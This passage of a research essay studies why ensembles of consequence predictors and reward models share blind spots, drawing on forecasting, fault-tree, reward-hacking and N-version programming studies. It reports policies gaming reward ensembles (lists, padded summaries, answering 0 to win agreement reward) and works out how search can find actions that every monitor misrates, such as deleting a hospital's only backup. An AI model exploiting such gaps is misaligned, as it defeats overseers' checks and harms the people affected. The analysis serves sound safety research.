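In the other, an agent had to pour water into a mug next to a live power strip. The guardrail first blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the new forecast still mentioned the live strip but described the hazard as manageable and put the risk at 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7. The agent poured the water and failed the safety check. This forecast included the hazard but rated it too low, whereas the one about the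 compliance report omitted the harm.

### Forecasts that are too extreme

Language models don't always underestimate extremes. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) studied quantities whose growth accelerates and may then suddenly stop, such as infections in an epidemic. They asked up to 30 models for a range of values, including a 90th percentile, which the true value should exceed only one time in ten. On these problems, more capable models made worse long-range forecasts.

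In one test, the models received the first 60 steps of simulated epidemics and forecast up to 210 steps ahead. In each epidemic, infections grew exponentially until a public health intervention brought them down. More capable models tended to forecast worse, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between general capability and forecast quality. When the quantity grew linearly before a similar fall, the correlation was +0.61, so a sudden fall alone does not make more capable models forecast worse.

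Merrill and colleagues explain that more capable models recognise the accelerating trend and extend it further, which raises their 90th percentile but leaves their 10th percentile about where it was. The same thing happened with real measles data from 1,339 state-level seasons in the United States. More capable models made better forecasts two weeks ahead, with a correlation of +0.64, but worse ones 20 weeks ahead, with a correlation of −0.41. The researchers did not select these seasons for unusual peaks or crashes, but they chose their data on COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation because growth had stopped. The correlations in those data were between −0.54 and −0.67. The effect did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively.

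A forecast that is too high can overstate or understate harm, depending on what it measures. Predicting too many infections overstates the harm. But the housing forecasts started from prices at the end of 2005, shortly before the US market fell, and a lender who relied on a forecast of continued growth would have underestimated the danger. Fortuna and Bertalanič's small models, in contrast, tended to underestimate very large quantities.

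Exaggerating one harm can also make an overlooked harm more likely. If all the predictors overstate the damage from an action with an obvious, fast-growing risk, the policy may choose an alternative whose danger they all miss.

Telling the models the subject did not always help. When Merrill and colleagues told them that the figures were COVID-19 cases in a named country, the more capable models became the better forecasters. For hyperinflation, naming the subject made no difference, even though the models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 checks. While forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise them but, as in the power strip example, gave that possibility too little weight. It followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

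The choice of score can hide these errors too. In forecasts about a strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45) but worse when the score covered the whole range of possible values (−0.42). A benchmark with only yes-or-no questions would have shown only the improvement.

### Harms that are not on the list

A predictor may also leave out a harm because nothing in its instructions points to that harm. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a similar problem in people. A fault tree is a branching diagram of the ways something can go wrong. Theirs showed why a car might fail to start.

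Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe the experiment. One group of students saw six named types of problem, such as battery, fuel and ignition problems, plus a branch called "all other problems". Two other groups each saw only three of the six, plus the "other" branch. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failed starts belonged under each branch. The instructions warned that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

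Students who saw the full tree put 7.8 per cent of failures under "other". That share should have risen to 46.8 per cent for the group whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief, because those failures now belonged under "other", but it only doubled. About four fifths of the probability that should have moved to "other" went to the three named problems still in the tree. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail.

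Professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as non-experts. *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1985) adds that people judged a tree with half the causes removed to be about as complete as the full one. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not move enough probability to "other".

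The original researchers attributed the result to availability, the tendency to judge something likely if examples come easily to mind. But people might also have been unsure which branch a cause belonged to, or trusted that a credible diagram would name every important cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by varying the credibility of the story that came with the tree and by studying separately how people thought of causes and how they sorted them. They found that availability was a broad source of error, that ambiguous categories added to it, and that credibility explained none of the effect.

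Telling people that the diagram was incomplete might have solved the problem if they had simply trusted it too much. An availability problem is harder to fix, because a general warning does not bring the missing cause to mind. Kaplan and Garrick's proposal to add an "other" category to every list of scenarios could face the same difficulty. If language models behave like the students, they will assign too little probability to that category.

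Nobody appears to have published this experiment with language models. The closest evidence comes from *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, which varied the rules given to the predictors. Some got the full rules for the task, some got rules extracted from a training set and, in the household tasks, some got only general safety advice. The scoring always used the full rules. In the household tasks, high accuracy alongside weak recall was especially common when the predictors did not have the full rules. A predictor may have no way to work out a rule it has never seen, so this result differs somewhat from the fault-tree effect. But it suggests that if a designer gives every predictor in an ensemble the same incomplete list of rules, they may all miss the same harms, even if they are very different models.

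Availability can also make people overestimate a danger. Slovic and colleagues report that people's estimates of the number of deaths from various causes correlated at about 0.70 with the number of deaths reported in newspapers. The two newspapers in the study ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Language models also learn from text that people chose to write. If they pick up the same bias, they may readily foresee fires and murders but overlook less dramatic losses, such as the deletion of a hospital's only copy of its records.

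### How often do all the predictors miss the same harm?

The forecasting tests score each model separately. Separate scores still place limits on joint failure. Suppose that predictor $i$ flags a share $r_i$ of the harmful cases, and let $M$ be the share that every predictor misses. Then

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1-\sum_i r_i\Big) \;\le\; M \;\le\; \min_i\,(1-r_i)$$

The lower limit applies when no two predictors flag the same case, and the upper limit when the best predictor flags everything the others flag.

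Lin and colleagues report the scores needed to calculate these limits for the Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents. SafePred flagged 37.5 per cent of the unsafe runs, and TRACES, another guardrail that tracks how risk develops, flagged 16.2 per cent. Together they flagged at most 53.7 per cent, so at least 46.3 per cent of the unsafe runs escaped both. Two predictors with recall this low will share many misses, however different their errors are.

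Adding a stronger predictor makes the limits less informative. DreamGuard flagged 74.2 per cent of the same runs, so the share that all three missed could be anywhere from 0 to 25.8 per cent. If their misses were independent, the share would be about 13.5 per cent. Finding the actual figure would require counting the runs that none of the three flagged.

Even that count would not directly measure shared omissions of severe consequences. Some guardrails give warnings that do not specify the predicted harm, and the benchmark does not distinguish minor violations from disasters. The results for current guardrails also do not show how often an ensemble of the strongest language models would fail.

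The claim that ensembles overlook severe consequences together is an inference from two findings. Single predictors miss many risky actions, and different models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. It is reasonable to expect different models to miss some of the same severe harms, but neither finding shows how many. Severe harms could be easier to foresee than ordinary rule violations because people write about them more, or harder if they depend on unusual details, such as a fact about one hospital's servers.

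## What happens when a policy is optimised against an ensemble with a shared error?

Even if the predictors all miss the same severe harm for only a few actions, training can lead the policy to choose those actions often. Training reinforces high-scoring actions, whether they are good or every predictor has missed what is wrong with them.

### How search finds rare errors

Best-of-K is a simple form of search that generates K candidate actions, scores them and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose the hospital's agent is looking for ways to free storage, and 999 in 1,000 of the actions it might propose are harmless and worth 5 units. The other 1 in 1,000 deletes something irreplaceable and is worth −10, but every predictor leaves out the loss and scores the action at 10. The average error for a randomly picked action is only 0.02 units.

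| Candidates (K) | Chance of choosing a harmful action | Average predicted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.2 | −4.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −10.0 |

As the search widens, the predicted score rises and the true value falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking. The predictors agree on every candidate, so an uncertainty penalty subtracts nothing from the predicted score.

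Searching less would help here, since the agent picks a harmful action only 1 per cent of the time when it has ten candidates. But training a policy is a long search in which each round makes high-scoring actions more common, so the next round starts with more candidates that the predictors overrate.

### A limit on the overstatement

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on how far the ensemble's mean score can overstate the value of the chosen candidate. Let $z_k$ be the error in the mean score of candidate $k$. The chosen candidate's error cannot exceed the largest of the K errors, so it is enough to limit that. Suppose that the errors average zero and that their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $v$. Then for any positive $\lambda$,

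$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k z_k\big] \;\le\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda z_k}\big] \;\le\; \frac{\ln K}{\lambda} + \frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The right side is smallest when $\lambda = \sqrt{2\ln K / v}$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{overstatement of the chosen candidate}\big] \;\le\; \sqrt{2\,v\,\ln K}$$

The full theorem adds any error that is the same for every candidate, which raises the score but does not affect the choice. The chosen candidate can also be worse than the best one available. The average loss is at most twice the limit above, because the ensemble may both overrate the chosen candidate and underrate the best one.

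In the two earlier ensembles of five predictors, each predictor's error had a variance of 10. The error in the mean prediction had a variance of 2 when all the error was individual and 9.2 when most of it was shared. If the errors are normal, the limits with 1,000 candidates are 5.3 and 11.3 units respectively. With 100 predictors in each ensemble, the first limit drops to 1.2 but the second only to 11.2.

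The limit grows slowly with the amount of search, from 11.3 for 1,000 candidates to 15.9 for a million. Afrin and Shihab also simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K with normally distributed errors. The average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its limit, and the loss compared with the best candidate never exceeded 12 per cent of its own limit. If the true values are also normally distributed and independent of the errors, more search still improves the choice on average, though by less than the scores suggest.

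Errors from shared blind spots are rare and large, so their variance is too small to use as $v$. In the storage example, the variance is only 0.4. With 1,000 candidates, that gives a limit of about 2.3 units, but the actual average overstatement is 12.6. The theorem still holds, because $v$ has to cover the tail of the errors and not just their variance. Here $v$ must be about 29, which raises the limit to 20 units, the full size of the error. Afrin and Shihab warn that heavy-tailed errors can make an estimate based on variance far too optimistic.

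Training a policy can also break the assumption that the errors average zero over the candidates. The theorem allows a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors still average zero and have light tails given everything the search has seen. This condition fails once a policy has learned to propose the actions that every predictor overrates, so Afrin and Shihab do not extend the guarantee to repeated policy training.

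### Search against real reward models

Afrin and Shihab then audited small open reward models. In one test, two small language models each wrote 32 answers per question, and an ensemble chose the answer it scored highest. A separate reward model was used as the measure of true quality. Using four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's quality from 1.19 to 0.80 for one writer and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the other. The gap in quality between the chosen answer and the best available one fell much less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. The four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because any error in the separate reward model shifts all the measured errors together and so looks like shared error.

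Another audit avoided this difficulty by using school maths problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and 44 of the problems had at least one correct answer. Choosing answers by the mean score of five reward models gave a correct answer for 12 problems. Using the minimum score or the uncertainty penalty instead gave 13 each, a difference well within chance. The single reward model that had done best on separate data picked a correct answer for nine. The mean of five was correct 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single model (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8).

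The ensemble helped in this audit, but penalising disagreement among its members added almost nothing to plain averaging. Only about 3 per cent of the writer's answers were correct, so the result may not hold for stronger models. Eighty pairs of answers were too few to certify a limit on the error any tighter than the range of the scores. A useful limit would have needed about 100,000 pairs.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same tastes

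The most detailed evidence on what search does to an ensemble comes from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023), a Google study of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without factual errors. The researchers pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, which sets a network's starting values and the sample of text it learns from. The researchers then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, again with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size.

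On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones correctly predicted which of two summaries people preferred 71.4 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of these models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they agreed only 40 per cent of the time.

The scores also show how overstatement grows. In the table, one of the largest reward models picks a summary, and then other reward models score its choice:

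| Candidates | The model that chose | Models with the same pretraining seed | Models with a different pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

With only one candidate summary, there is no selection, so the average scores are the same. With 64 candidates, the model that chose the summary rates it 0.53 higher than models with different pretraining do. Models that share its pretraining also overrate the summary, by about half as much. An error that all 25 models share does not appear in the table.

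The researchers then built ensembles of five and had them choose the best of 64 summaries. The win rate is the share of posts for which a larger reward model preferred the ensemble's choice to a summary from the original policy. For the largest reward models, the rates were:

| Reward models | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
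| Five with different fine-tuning seeds only | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| One alone | 85.3% | – | – |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single models, and the kind whose members were pretrained differently did better. The uncertainty penalty did slightly worse than the plain mean overall, but slightly better with the smallest reward models, at 73.1 per cent against 72.1. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that high variance may matter more at that size.

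Training a policy with reinforcement learning moved it much further from its starting point than choosing among 64 summaries did. In some runs, the larger reward model's scores fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members had different pretraining. The larger reward model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, a different language model that had not been trained on that data, showed more over-optimisation.

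Some failures remained in every ensemble. In the human preference data for the assistant task, about 8 per cent of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50 per cent of the policy's answers were lists. Training against three of the ensemble's members separately had a similar effect.

In the Reddit task, training against the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post. The summaries people had preferred were slightly longer, but not close to that length. When the goal was factual accuracy, the policy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong, and every member of the ensemble rewarded these summaries.

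Eisenstein and colleagues explain that the policy began producing text unlike the reward models' training data, where the models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction. These runs used the ensemble's mean as the reward. An uncertainty penalty would probably have changed little, because the reward models agreed in favouring the features that the policy exploited.

### Why another study was more hopeful

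In the same year, Coste and colleagues found that cautious rules for combining reward models' scores nearly removed over-optimisation. They trained five small reward models and used them to choose among up to 12,500 answers. In the version meant to imitate human disagreement, 25 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Using the plain mean of the scores then led to over-optimisation, but using the minimum or a variance penalty did not. Ensembles raised the final true score by up to about 75 per cent over single reward models.

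With reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting model. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

The choice of ensemble does not explain Coste's better result. All five of Coste's reward models came from the same pretrained model and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the training data, which is the kind of ensemble that did worse in Google's tests. A weaker search does not explain it either, at least for best-of-K, because Coste used up to 12,500 candidates, almost 200 times as many as Google's 64.

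The source of the labels is a more likely explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgments, whereas Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model both to label the training data and to judge which answers were good. If that larger model overvalues long answers, smaller models that learn to do the same count as correct. The test can therefore detect errors in copying the larger model, but not the larger model's own errors about what people prefer.

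The wrong labels were also random. Five models trained on the same wrong labels may share some of the resulting error, but random mistakes don't give them a common bias towards length or lists. Much of the error that the policy exploited seems to have been specific to individual models. When the policy was trained on the plain mean, disagreement between the models rose to about 2.5 times its starting level, but with the variance penalty it rose by only about 20 per cent.

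Training time may have contributed too. Coste and colleagues stopped most reinforcement learning runs after 3,000 steps, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained each policy roughly until it stopped improving. Eisenstein's team also checked the text for specific recurring flaws, which an average score can obscure.

The two studies suggest that ensembles and penalties work well against errors specific to one model but poorly against errors the models share. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) is consistent with this. It shows the rate at which averaging reduces reward hacking when the reward models are random draws, such as separate training runs. Averaging does not remove any bias the runs share.

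### Newer tests

Recent experiments have found over-optimisation when language models are the evaluators. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school maths problems, with several language models' judgments as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, and the reward was smoother than with one evaluator. Later the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, because the model had learned faulty patterns of reasoning that most evaluators approved.

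A policy rewarded for agreement can learn to produce it. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a small model was rewarded when its answer matched the majority of its own attempts at the same question. It learned to give 0 as the final answer to different science problems, which earned the full reward because every attempt agreed. In one case it answered 0 even though its working contained the correct answer, 68.4 grams. A policy has less control over a consequence ensemble's predictions than over its own answers, but it could still learn to propose actions on which the predictors agree.

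Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim in *Pessimism's Paradox* that caution can increase reward hacking. They trained three versions of a 14-billion-parameter model on AI-generated preference judgments, each with a different level of conservatism, meaning how strongly training kept the model close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on the mean score of three reward models and compared that score with accuracy on maths problems. Their measure of damage from hacking rose with conservatism, from 31 to 43 to 146.

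This is weak evidence against uncertainty penalties because the experiment did not use one. It instead limited how far the policy moved in the earlier stage of training. The measure of damage is also fragile. It adds up only the periods when the ensemble's reward, relative to its starting value, was ahead of true accuracy. That reward was behind for most of the training, and the least conservative model had by far the largest swings.

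The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes a policy's answers less varied, which makes the policy more likely to exploit the reward models. But the variety was almost the same at all three levels of conservatism, and the proof in their appendix implies that it should increase with conservatism. Disagreement among the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.09, so a penalty on disagreement might have countered some of the damage. The study covered only three levels and one family of models, so it mainly shows that caution in one stage of training may not protect the next.

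Other work supports pessimistic rewards. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tuned a reward model to give cautious scores, and a policy trained on it did better without a KL penalty than with one. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves best-of-K selection in a setting it describes as deliberately simplified. Neither result shows that disagreement among predictors can reveal an error they all share.

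The closest test to a reward based on predicted consequences comes from online shopping. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026) describes a ByteDance system that chooses which products, videos and adverts to show a shopper. Its reward models learn from past clicks, orders and sales, then score new selections during training. The company compared a policy trained with one reward model against a policy trained with three, whose reward was their mean minus 0.01 standard deviations. Both ran in the same week-long randomised trial with real users:

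| Reward | Predicted gain in sales value | Actual gain in sales value per user |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 33.7% | 1.41% |
| Three, with an uncertainty penalty | 28.7% | 2.63% |

The single reward model predicted the larger gain but produced the smaller one, as expected from over-optimisation. However, the two columns measure different things, so the gap between them does not directly measure error. The penalty may also have contributed little. Its weight was tiny and, unlike the single model, the ensemble averaged three predictions and trained each member on a different part of the data. *OneTrans-GSR* acknowledges that the method does not correct biases that all three members share.

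### Do these results apply to predicted consequences?

Best-of-K favours overrated candidates whether the predictors score summaries or the effects of deleting files. The size of the problem may differ, partly because search has more effect when there are more options. If an agent can only choose between deleting and moving files, there are few candidates that could be overrated. An agent that writes advice or multi-step plans has as many options as a model that writes summaries.

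Modern consequence predictors may also share fewer crude errors. The reward models in the two 2023 studies had at most 3 billion parameters. A large language model that forecasts outcomes contains far more information about the world and may be less likely to rate an answer highly just because it is long. In the hindsight training of Liang and colleagues, the designer could also hide the chatbot's sales talk from the simulator, which removes one way to earn a false reward. In Google's tests, however, greater size did not remove the gap between reward models with different pretraining. Greater size also won't help a predictor determine whether a second copy of a backup exists if it has no access to that information.

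Failures are easier to notice in text than in commands. Eisenstein and colleagues could see that the answers had turned into lists and count the characters in a summary. A command to delete a backup looks the same whether or not that backup is the only copy, so a reviewer may see no change in the policy's behaviour to investigate.

A bad decision by the hospital agent can also do far more harm than a bad summary, but a win rate counts every loss equally. Suppose a new policy improves 99 per cent of the agent's decisions by 1 unit each and makes the other 1 per cent worse by 1,000 units. It wins 99 per cent of comparisons with the old policy but loses about 9 units per decision on average. An ensemble that raises the win rate from 85 to 90 per cent may therefore do nothing to prevent the most harmful errors.

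## Does training the predictors differently remove shared errors?

In Google's tests, ensembles did better when their reward models had different pretraining seeds, but the policies trained against them still wrote far too many lists. Designers can make larger changes than the seed by varying each predictor's architecture, training data, objective or developer, but each choice leaves some causes of shared error in place.

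| What differs | Shared errors it can reduce | What the predictors may still have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidents of the starting values and the order of examples | Data, design and objective |
| Architecture (the layout of the network) | Patterns that one design cannot represent | Data and objective |
| Training data | Mistakes and gaps in one collection of text | Gaps in every collection |
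| Objective | A bias that one kind of training rewards, such as a taste for long answers | Data |
| Developer | One company's choice of text, filters and human raters | Public text and standard methods |

Gaps shared by every collection of training data are the hardest to remove. Developers rely on much of the same public text, and some events are never written about. If hospitals that lose records this way don't disclose it, no predictor will have read about such a loss, whoever trained it. A predictor may still infer the danger from what else it knows about backups.

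### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced the same question decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of a program, and the system compares the results. The Airbus A310 used two such programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Like an uncertainty penalty, this comparison protects against a mistake in one program but not against the same mistake in both.

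*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for an anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work and required each program to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

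Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. If the failures had been independent, at least two programs would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The common mistakes appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from one university's teaching. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but not at the limited precision the program used. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

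One explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. Another is that testing catches unusual mistakes more easily, so most of those that remain are common ones. Testing could affect consequence predictors in the same way if developers correct the errors their tests reveal and leave the ones nobody thought to test for.

### Why separate work does not make failures independent

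Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show mathematically how hard inputs cause joint failures. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the proportion of all the programs that people might write for the task that would fail on it. This is the input's difficulty. If we draw two programs at random, the chance that both fail on $x$ is $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over the inputs gives

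$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

If two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would equal the squared mean of difficulty, but the variance of difficulty is added to it. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent only if practically every input is equally difficult. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, gives the example of aircraft control software, which finds landing in severe wind shear harder to handle than level flight in calm air. When one program fails, the input was probably hard, so a second program is more likely to fail too.

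Suppose that 1 per cent of inputs defeat each program 90 per cent of the time, and the rest defeat it 0.1 per cent of the time. Each program then fails on about 1 per cent of inputs overall. Independence predicts that two programs fail together on about 0.01 per cent, but the actual rate is

$$0.01 \times 0.9^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2 \approx 0.0081$$

or 0.8 per cent, about 80 times as high. Five programs all fail on 0.59 per cent of inputs, whereas independence predicts one in ten billion.

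For consequence predictors, $\theta(x)$ is the proportion of the available predictors that miss the harm of action $x$. If the description of a deletion omits that the files are the only copy, $\theta(x)$ may be close to 1. Adding more predictors of the same kind then hardly helps, even if their developers never communicate.

A designer can do better by choosing methods that find different inputs hard. If methods A and B have difficulties $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the same reasoning gives

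$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

When inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and joint failures are rarer than if the methods failed independently. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) established that this is possible. The benefit depends heavily on how much the hard inputs overlap. In the table, each method has the same failure rates as in the example above, but its own set of hard inputs.

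| Share of hard inputs that both methods find hard | Both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.81% | 81 times |
| Half | 0.41% | 41 times |
| A tenth | 0.083% | 8 times |
| None | 0.0019% | 0.2 times |

Even a small overlap between the inputs that are hard for each method accounts for most of the joint failures. To fail together less often than independent methods would, the methods must differ on nearly all the hard inputs, including ones the designer does not know about.

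Littlewood and Miller also found an optimal way to assign methods to versions in certain systems that work as long as one version does. Those systems resemble an ensemble that uses the minimum score, where only one predictor needs to detect the danger. For majority votes among three versions, they found no simple rule with conditions that people could check in practice. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001), concludes that diversity adds some reliability, but that it remains difficult to measure how much a particular system has gained.

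### The same experiment with AI programmers

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of students. It used 69 combinations of coding agent, language model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently.

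Using a different coding agent reduced shared failures only modestly. Among the 21 programs that failed, 55 per cent of pairs from different agents (87 of 158) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 65 per cent of pairs from the same agent (34 of 52). The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the task asked for the smallest circle that contains them. The circle through the points is much bigger when they form a long, flat triangle.

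Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one program failed 10,469 times, while the other 47 averaged about 173 failures. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting one bad program. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because at least two of their members were wrong on each one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a broader test, in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Majority votes of three or five programs achieved 43 to 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30 per cent when all the programs came from one model. Asking the models for unconventional solutions or step-by-step reasoning barely changed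 which tests the programs failed.

Failures coincided more often on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. This is a bad sign for predicting disasters, which often depend on unusual circumstances. The twelve models were mostly small or old, but Ron and colleagues found the same kind of overlap with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Different families and different companies

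Programs are easy to check, but forecasts and judgments are closer to what a consequence predictor produces. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families on questions about images. On the main benchmark, the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. By the earlier formula for the effective number of predictors, any number of models with a correlation of 0.67 are equivalent to at most 1.5 independent ones, and those with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to at most 1.9. Bugaud's calculation, which uses the whole table of correlations, gives 2.86 effective voters for the 17 models on that benchmark and between 2.5 and 3.6 across three benchmarks.

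Using models from different companies may not help even that much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. They tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and three Gemini models. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for pairs of models from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models. GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

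Differences in capability mattered much more. The correlation between one of these leading models and a small open one was only 0.07. Small models that differed only in their training seed had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different small models.

As with the exam questions, wrong labels may explain some of the overlap between leading models' errors. Hossain and colleagues found that adding random label errors hardly changed the correlation among small models. But GPT, Claude and Grok disagreed with the labels on only about 8 per cent of pairs, so a few wrong labels could account for much of their apparent error.

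Disagreement is even less informative when predictors share parts of a network. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tests a world model that predicts the movements of a four-legged robot. The model's designers penalise the reward according to how much five predictors disagree. But these predictors are small output layers on one common network, the "trunk", so each shares 89 per cent of its parameters with the others.

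Singh trained fully separate networks for comparison. Over forecasts of 100 steps, they improved the ratio of error to spread by a factor of 2.0 in a test on four stretches of movement and by 1.8 in a test on 20. The separate networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and when Singh made the sizes equal, the gain was too uncertain to confirm.

The separate networks' predictions still had too little spread. One step ahead, their squared error was 2.6 times what the spread implied, compared with 7.6 times for the shared trunk. The separate networks had the same design and learned from the same recordings, so they could still share errors. However, disagreement ranked errors well. Over 100 steps, the original system's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error.

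### Training predictors to disagree

Instead of hoping that separate training produces different errors, a designer can reward predictors for differing. One such method, negative correlation learning, subtracts a multiple of the disagreement from the ensemble's training loss. Let $y$ be the recorded value of an action, $D$ the variance of the predictors' scores and $\gamma$ the weight on disagreement. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity,

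$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-y)^2 - \gamma D = (\bar R-y)^2 + (1-\gamma)D$$

If $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, disagreement still increases the loss, but by less than in ordinary training. The smaller penalty helps when the predictors cannot all fit the data, because it encourages errors that cancel out. If they can all fit the data, the loss is still lowest when they all predict the recorded value.

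Suppose every deletion in the training data was harmless and worth 10 units. Five predictors that all output 10 have a loss of zero, so this training does not push any of them to account for lost records. If $\gamma$ is 1, scores of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 do equally well, because only their mean matters. The resulting spread is arbitrary and does not reflect the risk. If $\gamma$ is above 1, the loss keeps falling as the scores move further apart.

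A designer could instead reward disagreement only on actions that have no recorded outcome. This might make the ensemble more cautious about unfamiliar actions, but it might not help with deleting old backups, which looks familiar.

Dudley and Eisenberg (2026), in *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, propose a similar approach for epidemic forecasting, though they have not tested it. They suggest penalising a new model for making errors that correlate with an existing ensemble's, and giving it new kinds of data. The COVID-19 case forecasts they analysed had an average error correlation of about 0.60, although some of this must come from turns in the epidemic that surprised every forecaster. The official ensemble of 28 models was only 1 per cent more accurate than the best single model.

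New data seem more promising than the penalty, which can make a model's errors different without giving it information the other models lack. Wastewater measurements might show an outbreak before reported cases do, and training a predictor on private incident reports might give it information about losses that never appeared in public text. Dudley and Eisenberg expect greater diversity to reduce the biases that all the models share.

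### Choosing predictors that err differently

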